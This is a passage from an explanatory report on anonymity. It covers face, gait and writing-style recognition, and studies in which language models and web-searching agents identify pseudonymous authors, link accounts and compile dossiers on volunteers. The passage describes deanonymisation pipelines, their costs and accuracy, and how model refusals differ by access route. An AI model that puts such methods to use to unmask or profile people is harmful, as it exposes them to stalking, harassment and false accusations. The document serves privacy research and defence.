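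The gallery also held an unusual amount of material on each person, with an average of 90 photographs and a dozen videos. The people being searched for had cooperated with the researchers, who recorded them indoors from several angles. Hardly anyone has given a government that much material. A passport office, for example, has one photograph of Ruth's face and nothing that shows how she walks.

Distance protects a bare face less than one might expect. Hom and colleagues found that face recognition could work at 300 metres, even through the shimmer of warm air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres. Their subjects were cooperative and the camera had a long lens. Magnification made a difference in *GaitFace* (2026), where face recognition deteriorated at distances of up to 100 metres and from raised cameras but remained accurate with optical zoom. Gait recognition performed poorly in the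 same tests when the angle, clothes or carried objects changed. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, calls identification from the air very challenging "even for humans".

### Limping on purpose

Ruth could try to change her walk, perhaps by putting a pebble in her shoe. Huang Yongzhen, the head of the Chinese gait recognition company Watrix, told the Associated Press in 2018 that limping or hunching over would not fool its software, because it analyses the whole body. Police in Beijing and Shanghai were already using the software at the time. Huang co-wrote both silhouette papers described above, but neither includes tests on people who limp on purpose, so this remains a seller's claim.

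The claim is still plausible. A limp doesn't change the length of Ruth's legs or the width of her shoulders, and FarSight often put the right person on its shortlist from body shape alone. She would also have to keep up the limp for as long as she was on camera. If she forgot it for one street, an investigator could compare the limp with her normal walk.

In *Smartphone-Based Gait Recognition*, Muaaz and Mayrhofer (2017) tested a related skill, imitating another person's walk. They used a phone that recognised its owner's walk through its motion sensor, and hired five professional actors who specialised in imitating body movements. Each actor tried to walk like someone of similar build, with live feedback on how close they were getting. The phone did not accept any of them as its owner. In 29% of the attempts, the actors' steps became less regular, which made the imitation worse.

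This is reassuring for phone owners, but Ruth has an easier task than the actors because she only needs to walk differently enough from usual, not like a particular person. The phone didn't accept the actors as the people they were imitating, but we can't tell from this whether it would still have recognised them as themselves. To find out, researchers would have to build a gallery from people's normal walks and search it with videos of the same people trying to avoid recognition.

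### Police searches without faces

Police can search other cameras for the coat and rucksack of a person they have already seen, so they often don't need software to name that person from a single video. O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review in May 2025 that Track, a tool from the American company Veritone, searches recorded video for people by body size, sex, hair, clothing and accessories, without using faces. Track had 400 customers, including local police forces and universities, and federal prosecutors had begun using it in August 2024. Some American cities and states restrict face recognition by police, and a tool that never analyses a face may fall outside those rules.

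BriefCam, an Israeli company, offers a similar search in software that police in several countries have used. An officer can filter hours of video for, say, a man in a red top with a bag, or select one person and search for others who look like them.

In a search of this kind, a person usually wears the same clothes in every clip, so the software avoids the problem that lowered IDWorld's accuracy on unfamiliar footage. Clothing then helps to identify the person, especially if it is unusual. Ngan and colleagues noted that a person who always wears the same patterned mask could also be easier to identify. The results can still be wrong because two people may own the same popular jacket, so an officer has to check whether the clips fit together in time and place.

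The gunman who killed the insurance executive Brian Thompson in Manhattan in December 2024 wore a hood and a mask. Police collected video of his movements around the city and published pictures from a hostel where a man they believed to be the gunman had lowered his mask at the front desk. Five days after the shooting, an employee at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania reported a customer who resembled the man in the pictures, and police arrested Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with the murder. Mangione was wearing a mask in the restaurant, but the published pictures had already shown the suspect's face.

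### Whom a disguise still defeats

Schneier argued that if cameras could not capture faces, observers could switch to gait or some other trait. The evidence supports this for following a person over a short time, or for recognising one of a few hundred people whom the observer has already recorded well. Identifying a masked stranger in the street by her walk is much harder, because the observer needs a set of recorded walks that includes hers, so the mask still protects her from some observers.

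A face search website looks for similar faces in pictures from the internet, so a woman's former partner will probably learn little by uploading a photo of her in a mask and sunglasses. But if he took the photo himself, he might not need the website, because he might recognise her coat or the way she walks. She is safer from someone who knows her well if he never sees her, in person or on video.

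A shop that Ruth visits in a mask can probably follow her from aisle to aisle by her clothes. To link this visit to last month's, when she wore a different outfit, the shop would have to pick her out from thousands of customers, using software that may never have been trained on footage from its cameras. IDWorld failed more often than not at a similar task with only 100 people. The task becomes much easier if Ruth wears the same coat every week or once wore it there without a mask.

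Police in many countries can search passport, driving licence or custody photographs, so they may have a picture of Ruth without her mask. The 5% failure rate in the NIST test comes from comparing one traveller with one photo, so it can't be used to predict how often such a search would find her. In a gallery of millions, many more people would resemble her around the eyes. She might still make the shortlist if the camera picture is good, but might not if it is a poor one taken from above with a cap in the way. In a serious enough case, officers can instead trace her back through the cameras to where she put the mask on, or to her front door.

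That gives Ruth a reason to think about where she changes. A mask hides very little if she puts it on in front of a station camera, because the same video shows her face and clothes a moment earlier. If she puts on the mask and changes her coat and trousers somewhere without cameras, investigators can't find her by looking for the same outfit. They would have to compare everyone who went in with everyone who came out, which is easy for a public toilet that six people used that hour and much harder for a crowded department store with several exits.

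## Recognition by writing style

Ruth posts on a public forum under a pseudonym, but anyone can still see how she punctuates, which words she favours and what she knows about. Readers have long used such signs to guess who wrote a text, and scholars began counting them in the nineteenth century.

### Counting common words

Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written the same twelve essays in *The Federalist*, an American political series from the 1780s. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often the two men used common words such as "and" and "to", and concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

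*A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods* (Stamatatos, 2008) explains that function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, work well for identifying authors because they appear in every text whatever its subject, and writers choose them largely without thinking. A few hundred of them are enough for a comparison. Classical stylometric programs also count punctuation marks and short character sequences, such as every run of four characters, which capture word endings, spacing and habitual misspellings. The programs then select the candidate author whose texts have the most similar counts.

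Each habit of word choice reveals little about who wrote a text, so a program has to combine many of them. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Narayanan, who had earlier traced Netflix subscribers by their film ratings, gives the example of "since" and "because". People use the two words in different proportions, but knowing someone's proportion typically yields less than 1 bit of information.

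Before 2012, researchers had rarely compared more than a few hundred authors. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested 100,000 bloggers, with about 20 posts from each, according to Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?*. They gave software three posts from one blog and had it look for the source. Its first choice was right in over 20% of cases, and the right blog was among its top 20 in about 35%. Letting the software decline to guess raised its precision from 20% to over 80% but halved the number of authors it found. The right blog was always among the candidates, and posts from the same blog tend to share subjects as well as style, so a blogger who also wrote anonymously elsewhere would have been harder to find.

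Writers could also defend themselves by hiding their usual style or imitating someone else's. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) found in *Adversarial stylometry* that people with no training defeated several stylometric methods this way. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, such efforts cut the accuracy of standard methods almost to chance on new 500-word essays. The institute advises more caution with longer texts, or when a writer needs to stay anonymous for a long time.

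### One text and no list of suspects

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model named her, although she was logged out and using a private browser window (SFist, *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words*, 2026). Piper writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that it also recognised her from something she had written in high school. Mills replied in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that current models had no chance of recognising a lesser-known blogger, even from a month of daily posts, and that at least once a model had mistaken someone else in Piper's niche for Piper.

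Both could be right, and anecdotes can't show how many writers are in Piper's position. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18,677 texts, giving each model one text at a time and asking who had written it. The models could use only the text and what they had learned in training, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples to compare. Each model had to list its clues with quotations, weigh them, and give a name and a level of confidence. The researchers first removed bylines and similar labels. They also avoided chat apps, which can pass a user's account details to the model. In an early run, a coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address as evidence.

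The largest set of texts consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews of submitted papers, written by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote which review. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had been one of the conference's programme chairs, had approval from his university's ethics board to use the reviews. He ran these tests himself so that his co-authors never saw the reviews.

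Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was right for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test that anyone can download, was right for 5%.

Anyone trying to identify a reviewer would start with the list of reviewers on the conference website. When given the 3,672 names on that list, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews, up from 55% without it. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had opted out of the list, so Fable 5.2 picked the right name for about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was on it.

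These reviewers are a better test of whether writers can stay anonymous than the people Lermen and colleagues studied, because the reviewers were promised anonymity. But few of them had any reason to disguise their prose in 2020, so the result doesn't show whether someone who did disguise their writing could still be identified.

For the remaining tests, Desai and colleagues used 398 reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files, and public writing that appeared after 22 September 2026, too late to be in Fable 5.2's training data. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 56% of the contributed reviews, a co-author of 46% of recent papers on language processing, the author of 32% of short stories and novel excerpts, and the account behind 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments. It named the reviewer of 21% of journal peer reviews, but a detection program had labelled about half of those reviews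 as AI-written. Without the labelled reviews, the figure was 39%. For reviews from the Nature family of journals, it was 78%.

Every comment in the Reddit test had at least 200 words, and the researchers left out any that mentioned the username or linked to a personal page. A correct answer was the commenter's username, which Reddit already displays above the comment. The danger is to someone who posts similar text elsewhere, unsigned or under a second pseudonym. Even then, an observer learns only which Reddit account she uses, and would have to find her legal name some other way, for instance from what the account discloses.

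The models' stated confidence makes them more useful to an observer than their overall accuracy suggests. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. They included about four-fifths of its correct answers, so an observer who ignored the rest would lose little. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. This supports Lermen and colleagues' argument that a well-calibrated system can decline to answer when the evidence is weak. But the 87% comes from a sample with many well-known writers. On a forum where hardly anyone has published much, the model would identify fewer people correctly, and mistakes could make up a larger share of its confident answers.

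### Whose writing the models recognise

Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing a model is likely to have seen. Desai and colleagues counted each Reddit account's posts and comments in the same subreddit, or topic forum, over twelve months.

| Posts and comments in a year | Named by Fable 5.2 | Named by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 33% | 18% |
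| 201–500 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 69% | 36% |

Recognition also varied with the subject of the forum. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suspect this is because AI companies train their models on more text about programming. Fiction followed the same pattern as Reddit. Fable 5.2 recognised every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but 4% of stories by authors who had no profile there.

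Outsiders can't inspect these models' training data, so the researchers gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. This crude measure predicted successful identification better than the number of posts did. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews written by people it had rated 3, and for none written by people it had rated 0. Over five runs of the Reddit test, it was right every time for 93% of comments from the most familiar accounts, and for 0.4% of comments from unfamiliar ones.

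So Mills's reply to Piper still holds for most people, who have published little or nothing under any name. If Ruth has only ever put a few posts online, a model that sees only her latest one will almost certainly fail to name her. The people at risk are writers who have a large body of work under their real name and also write anonymously. Piper described this group in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*.

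That group is growing, though. Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit accounts as Opus 5.5 had. More computing time also improves accuracy. When the researchers let Fable 5.2 reason for as long as it could, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on accounts it had rated slightly familiar and from 0% to 8% on unfamiliar ones, but hardly changed on very familiar ones.

An observer who has samples of someone's writing doesn't need a model that has seen that person's writing before. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, search for texts by the same author among tens of thousands of candidates. Their method divides the candidates into small groups and has a language model pick the text in each group that most resembles the anonymous one. The selected texts are then compared in further rounds. On anonymous reviews, the method found texts by the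 same author far more often than chance would. Although Ruth has never published anything, a former partner with years of her messages could try something much simpler, by having a model compare some of the messages with a few forum posts they suspect she wrote.

### What she writes and how she writes it

A model may recognise a writer by style or by content, and the difference matters to anyone trying to stay anonymous. When Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper for *Nature Sustainability*, it cited both. The reviewer had described themselves as mainly a wellbeing researcher and had a specialist's view of a debate about income and happiness. They also used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. But a model's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, so it is safer to look at what happens when some of the clues are missing.

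Reviewers who cite their own papers are easier to identify. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who had done so, compared with 17% of the others. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so about three-quarters of its correct answers came from reviews without one. Removing self-citations is sensible, but most of the risk would remain.

A model can infer a good deal about who wrote a research paper from its subject alone. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that their detection program had labelled as human-written, and asked Opus 5.5 to name one junior and one senior researcher who worked on the problem. Given five keywords, it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. The last increase isn't all due to style, because the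 full text also adds content, including citations.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, also found that a title and abstract carry clues to the author. They had an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, pick the author from five researchers who worked on similar subjects. It ranked the right one first 42% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers did the same task and were right 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so their score is a poor benchmark for the model. The model did much better when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields. It seems easier to infer an author's speciality from an abstract than to tell specialists in the same field apart.

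Identifying who wrote a review depends less on the subject. Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when it saw the review itself. Many people could have reviewed any given paper, so the model must have used something in the review, whether its phrasing or the reviewer's opinions.

The closest thing to a test of style alone is an anecdote. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Claude named the author from two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject Stevens had hardly mentioned online before. One success can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests that a well-known writer can't rely on a change of subject to stay anonymous.

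### Having a model rewrite the text

If writers can be identified by their style, they can ask a language model to replace it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the content the same. It rewrote each text twice, and the table gives the average accuracy on the two versions.

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
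|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed private reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Rewriting hid the private reviewers best and did little to hide who wrote the papers, at least from Opus 5.5. This fits the earlier tests, in which the models had apparently recognised the private reviewers largely by their phrasing. Rewording a paper doesn't change its subject or citations. All of the private reviews came from six people, however, so the size of the drop in recognition may not apply to reviewers in general.

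Rewriting protected famous writers the least. Opus 5.5 had rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 stories. It named 32 of them from the original texts and still named 27 or 28 after rewriting. The researchers didn't test Fable 5.2 on rewritten texts, but it did better than Opus 5.5 on every kind of original, so these figures probably understate what the best current model can do.

Letting AI write the whole text seems to hide the writer's identity better. For the journal reviews that the detection program had labelled as AI-written, the models identified the reviewer only 1% to 4% of the time. Reviewers who rely on AI may be less well known to begin with, which would exaggerate the effect. But when a model writes a review, many of the points also come from the model, so the review contains less of the reviewer's own thinking. That would largely defeat the purpose for someone like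 Ruth, who wants to write about her own day. She would also have to give her draft to the company that runs the model, unless she used one on her own computer.

A disguise that works for one post may fail over many. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out that nearly all rewriting methods treat each text separately, while a real observer can collect everything an account has posted. It cites an earlier experiment in which software ranked the right Reddit author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time from one comment and 93% of the time from 16. Those comments weren't disguised, so the figures don't measure how quickly a rewritten account would reveal its owner. They do suggest Ruth should worry less about any one post than about keeping the same pseudonym for years.

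### Whether uniform prose shelters anyone

Many people already use AI to polish their writing, without meaning to hide their identity. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that this makes prose more uniform. They had three older models polish Reddit stories and scientific papers written before ChatGPT. Across models and datasets, variation in the complexity of the writing typically fell by 21% to 50%, while the meaning stayed almost the same. They also found that variation declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

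If more people write alike, each habit of style reveals less about the writer, which should in principle protect everyone a little, as EFF hopes widespread encryption will. Sourati and colleagues tested something close to this by training software to predict writers' traits from their original texts and then applying it to polished versions. For political party, the software's score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where chance would give 0.49. For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, almost to the chance level of 0.24.

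Polishing nearly hid the writers' ages but left clear signs of their politics. The software had learned only from unpolished texts, and an observer who trained it on polished ones might recover more. Polishing also skewed the software's mistakes, making it more likely to take writers for older people, men or Democrats. A woman whose polished posts made her look like an older man would have avoided an accurate profile, but a company could still treat her according to the wrong one.

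AI polishing protects less well against identification, because it leaves the content alone. It may even make some people easier to find. If most of a forum's members let AI smooth their sentences, those who don't will stand out more, which is the dependency on difference that Barocas and Levy describe. Ruth could have her posts polished too, but that would be a serious loss to someone who writes well and cares about her own voice, particularly if she started using a pseudonym in order to say what she liked in her own way.

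### Writing that cannot be withdrawn

Ruth can change how she writes, but she cannot take back what models have already learned from her. Training on a text adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, and deleting the text from a website afterwards does not change them. Desai and colleagues conclude that people with a large public record, such as established authors and very active forum users, are permanently exposed.

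The same learning makes forgery possible. The researchers had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of 565 Reddit accounts, giving it only the username and the subreddit, and then asked the same model who had written them. For 45% of the accounts that it had both rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one of the two imitations to the account's owner. Such imitations could mislead someone who trusts the model to identify authors, though this test doesn't establish whether they would fool a human reader.

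AI companies could make their models decline such requests, but refusals currently depend on how the model is accessed. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 when they connected to it directly. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

Deleting old posts can still be worthwhile because it may keep them out of models that companies train later. But it doesn't remove copies that other people have already made, and public forums are among the most copied parts of the internet.

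## AI agents that link accounts and compile dossiers

A model that can't identify Ruth by her writing style can still use what she writes about. Her posts mention a late bus, a dentist and a sister's wedding, and each detail rules out some of the people she could be. A human reader could always have done this, but it took hours and was rarely worth the effort.

### Guessing traits from ordinary posts

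In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for up to eight facts about each user, including age, sex, income, occupation and place of birth. In their best-known example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a right turn from the left-hand lane that is typical of Melbourne. About one person in 1,600 worldwide lives in Melbourne, so if the model correctly guesses that the commenter does, this comment has provided between 10 and 11 of the 33 bits needed to pick one person out of the world's population.

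The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of what human readers cost. But the researchers took the correct answers from people who had read the same comments, not from the users themselves. The result therefore shows that a model could replace a careful reader, who may also have been wrong. In a study by Radway and colleagues, phone owners rated just under half of the inferences that models made from their data as accurate.

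A guess that the writer is a nurse in her thirties from Melbourne still leaves an observer to find out which nurse she is.

### From traits to a name

Lermen and colleagues automated that search. Their system can look for the person behind an account, for the secret account of a known person, or for a second account with the same owner. It works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads an account's posts and summarises whatever might help to identify the owner, such as jobs, places, interests and remarks made in passing. It does the same for every candidate.
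2. **Search.** As in face recognition, software converts each summary into a list of numbers and picks out the nearest candidates. This is cheap enough to do with millions of profiles.
3. **Reason.** A more capable model compares the account with the shortlisted candidates in detail. It might reject a close match because the candidate finished university ten years too late.
4. **Calibrate.** The model states how confident it is in the match, and the system gives no name if the confidence is below a chosen threshold.

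The researchers tested the system by having it match users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, to their LinkedIn profiles. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it identified 45.1% of the users. An adapted version of the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on Netflix ratings identified 0.1%. Without its reasoning stage, the new system identified 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from that stage, which does the close comparison that previously needed a human investigator.

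The system did much worse at matching users across different film forums on Reddit, finding 2.8% of them at the same precision. The two tests differ in several ways, but one obvious difference is that people on Hacker News often discuss their work, which is also the main subject of LinkedIn profiles. Someone who only talks about films gives the system much less to compare.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used an agent, which is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. They gave it a summary of a Hacker News user's posts, and it searched the open web for that person without a list of candidates. It correctly named 226 of 338 users (67%) and wrongly named 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, one of academics and one of people discussing their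 careers, it correctly named 25% to 52% of users, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were correct.

All 338 Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn pages from their profiles. Before the test, the researchers removed these links, usernames and personal web addresses, but left in employers, universities, interests and the names of people the users knew. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The 67% is therefore a poor guide to Ruth's chances, though it is a good one for people who never tried to hide.

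The LinkedIn test was also closed-set, meaning every user was among the candidates. For every 1,000 users, the system would name about 451 correctly and 5 wrongly. If only 10 of the 1,000 were among the candidates, it would name four or five of them correctly, and if it still made about five mistakes, roughly half the names it gave would be wrong.

### The interviews Anthropic published

A more realistic test began by accident when Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in December 2025. Its AI had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details, and the script for most of the interviews assured participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

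In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of whom had mentioned published work. Widely available models searched the web for publications that fitted each description, and Li checked the most confident matches by hand, confirming the publication in six cases. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the search to a team. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

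Although the interviews were about work, being named could still harm participants. Some scientists had admitted doubting their technical skills or criticised their colleagues, and others described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release. The company replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had not withdrawn the dataset by 8 January 2026.

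Lermen and colleagues then tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine correct. In the other two cases, details in the transcript contradicted the scientist's public profile. Because no list of participants is public, neither team could be certain of its matches.

Wen and Li extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is far below the 67% on Hacker News, probably mostly because of who the people were and how much they had said. An office manager who describes a week's work has not published a paper about it, as a scientist who describes a project often has. Each participant had also given just one interview, while a Hacker News user may have commented for years. The 3.4% is a minimum because the researchers could not count the people their models missed.

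### Artificial interviews with known answers

To measure the misses, Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 artificial interviews about real people. Each person had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to a web page about themselves. A language model used facts from these pages to write an interview in the style of Anthropic's, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges did no better than chance at telling the artificial interviews from real ones.

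The researchers tried 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five each named 47% to 48% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download. The result applies to people who had sought some publicity, whereas Ruth has no web page about herself for an agent to find.

That probably matters more than how carefully she words her posts. When the right person appeared in an agent's search results, the agent named them more than 88% of the time. Agents had more trouble finding the person than recognising them. Accuracy fell without web search, but three of the open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

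The models' stated confidence was often a good guide to whether they were right. In the six strongest combinations with web search, between 18% and 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those given with high confidence. Other models' confidence ratings were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right 44% of the time when rated "high" confidence, and 97% of the time only when rated "very high". Lermen and colleagues are right that a well-calibrated system will seldom accuse the wrong person, but this does little to protect someone whose pursuer uses a badly calibrated one.

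Wen and Li also tried instructing the models to respect privacy, which reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6% on the interviews used for this test. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already come across the name while searching, and in 58% it still described what made the person distinctive. Anyone who could read the agent's search results might have found the name there.

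### Removing the clues from a text

People who publish interviews or medical notes usually use software to delete names, places, dates and similar details. This gives little protection against an agent. Wen and Li applied such software to a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the models' average accuracy, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

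*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a more thorough method called AURA. A model with web search first lists everything in the text that might help identify the speaker, beyond the usual age, sex and occupation. A second model rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those facts, and software marks every passage that changed. The system then drafts several replacements for the marked passages and leaves the rest alone. It chooses the version that reveals least about the speaker and breaks ties by choosing the one that keeps the most useful content.

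In an invented example, a speaker says she repairs church organs on a named island and lets AI draft her invoices. If only the island's name were deleted, very few people would fit the description. Replacing her job and location with "self-employed craftsperson" would make it fit thousands of people and keep the point about invoices.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, chosen because an agent had already traced them to a person or a small group. They then had three models attack the treated versions.

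| Treatment | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Standard software that removes names, dates and similar details | 26–40 |
| An earlier method that rewrites the text to hide eight basic traits | 10–12 |
| AURA | 0–7 |

This also removed about a quarter of the useful content. Li and colleagues found that a reader could still make 72% to 76% of the connections between a fact about the speaker and something the speaker had said. A sociologist studying how organ builders use AI, for example, would have lost the connection they needed.

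This is good evidence for the gradual view, because the method protected most of the people who had been easiest to find. But the attacking models were weaker than the best available in December 2026, so the numbers may already be too low. AURA also treats only one interview at a time. Ruth could apply the same idea by writing "an appointment" instead of naming her dentist, but she would have to stay vague over several years of posts, and many small details together could still identify her. She would also need to disguise her style if she has published much under her own name.

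### Dossiers on volunteers

An investigation can also start with a person's name and collect everything else. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this using only sources anyone can query online. According to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), these included social media, public registers, photographs and paid databases, some of which search data from past leaks. The agent needed a name and enough information to distinguish the person from others with the same name.

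The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier ran to 12,800 words, with 12 photographs, and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read their full dossier and completed a questionnaire rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% of them found at least one fact they had thought extremely hard to discover, and the median volunteer was surprised by 11 facts.

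One dossier gave overlapping dates for a volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner. The volunteer confirmed that it had revealed "infidelity I thought was well hidden". In another, the agent worked out a home address from the family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. A third identified a volunteer as the child of a colonel, though neither of them had ever mentioned the relationship publicly.

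The search could also start from a face. Clearview AI sells face searches to police forces. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reported in September 2026 that the company was testing a tool that uses a match to search for possible addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts. If such tools spread, a face match will reveal far more than a name, so Ruth's mask will matter more when it works.

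### Agents against private investigators

To compare costs, the researchers hired three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI. Antipov reports that they spent about four hours per volunteer and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, which is consistent with the paper's statement that agents matched professionals at an 18th of the cost.

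With an average of $70 to spend, the agent answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that had defeated all the investigators.

The contest favoured the agent by barring the investigators from interviewing witnesses or visiting places, which is a large part of what clients pay them for. It also had only seven volunteers, so one with an unusually rich online history could have shifted the percentages noticeably. Neither weakness is likely to account for an 18-fold difference in cost, but a good detective who could travel and interview people would probably still learn things that the agent could not.

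Volunteers also estimated how long a person would have needed to compile their dossier. The median was 30 hours, which would cost $2,160 at the investigators' rate. Most people have never tried to investigate anyone, so this figure is much rougher than the $284.

### Errors in the dossiers

Almost 97% of the 89 volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. In a detailed check of 20 dossiers, only about 3% of the claims were false, and about 2% more were impossible to settle. But the dossiers were long, and at that rate one with 200 claims would contain about six false ones.

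Some of the agent's errors were funny, such as taking a Facebook account that a family had set up for its cat to be a volunteer's sister. In another dossier, it wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which that volunteer said could end a career. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that 13% of the false statements assessed were thought capable of causing serious harm.

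The subject of a dossier can spot false details at once, but an employer or a jealous partner can't. If nearly everything they can check in a long document is true, they will probably believe the rest. Errors also don't protect the subject from a stalker, who is still likely to have the correct address.

### False clues planted on purpose

The researchers also tested whether someone could deliberately mislead the agent. According to 爱范儿, they planted harmless, reversible falsehoods online about one volunteer. These included a nonexistent girlfriend thanked in a research paper, a false birth year and home town on social media profiles, and slightly wrong internship dates on LinkedIn.

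The agent compared these details with other sources and described the volunteer in its dossier as engaging in deliberate, mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect. She made the agent spend about 5% more of its budget on checking, which would have cost an observer about $5 at the average dossier price of $100.

An experiment with one volunteer and a few modest lies can't show that false clues never work. They worked better in AgentDoxx, where replacing true details with false ones halved the models' accuracy, probably because the interviews no longer contained the true details. The volunteer's real birth year and home town were still available elsewhere online. A lie is easier to maintain on a new account than alongside ten years of honest records. The dossier also listed the volunteer's attempt to mislead as a fact about them, which supports Barocas and Levy's warning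 that people who try to protect themselves may stand out.

### The price of profiling a town

These prices make it possible to estimate what it would cost to investigate every resident of a town of 100,000.

| Investigation | Cost per resident | Cost for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, 55% of questions right | $16 | $1.6 million |
| Agent, 78% of questions right | $70 | $7 million |
| Agent, full dossier | about $100 | about $10 million |
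| Professional, 55% of questions right | $284 | $28.4 million |
| Professional, 30 hours' work | $2,160 | $216 million |

The last row also requires three million hours of work, or about 1,500 investigators for a year, and few governments could recruit that many for one town without anyone noticing. Doing the work by computer for $10 million would require no such staff. An observer could cut that bill to $1.7 million by spending $16 on each resident and commissioning full dossiers only on the 1,000 who looked most interesting.

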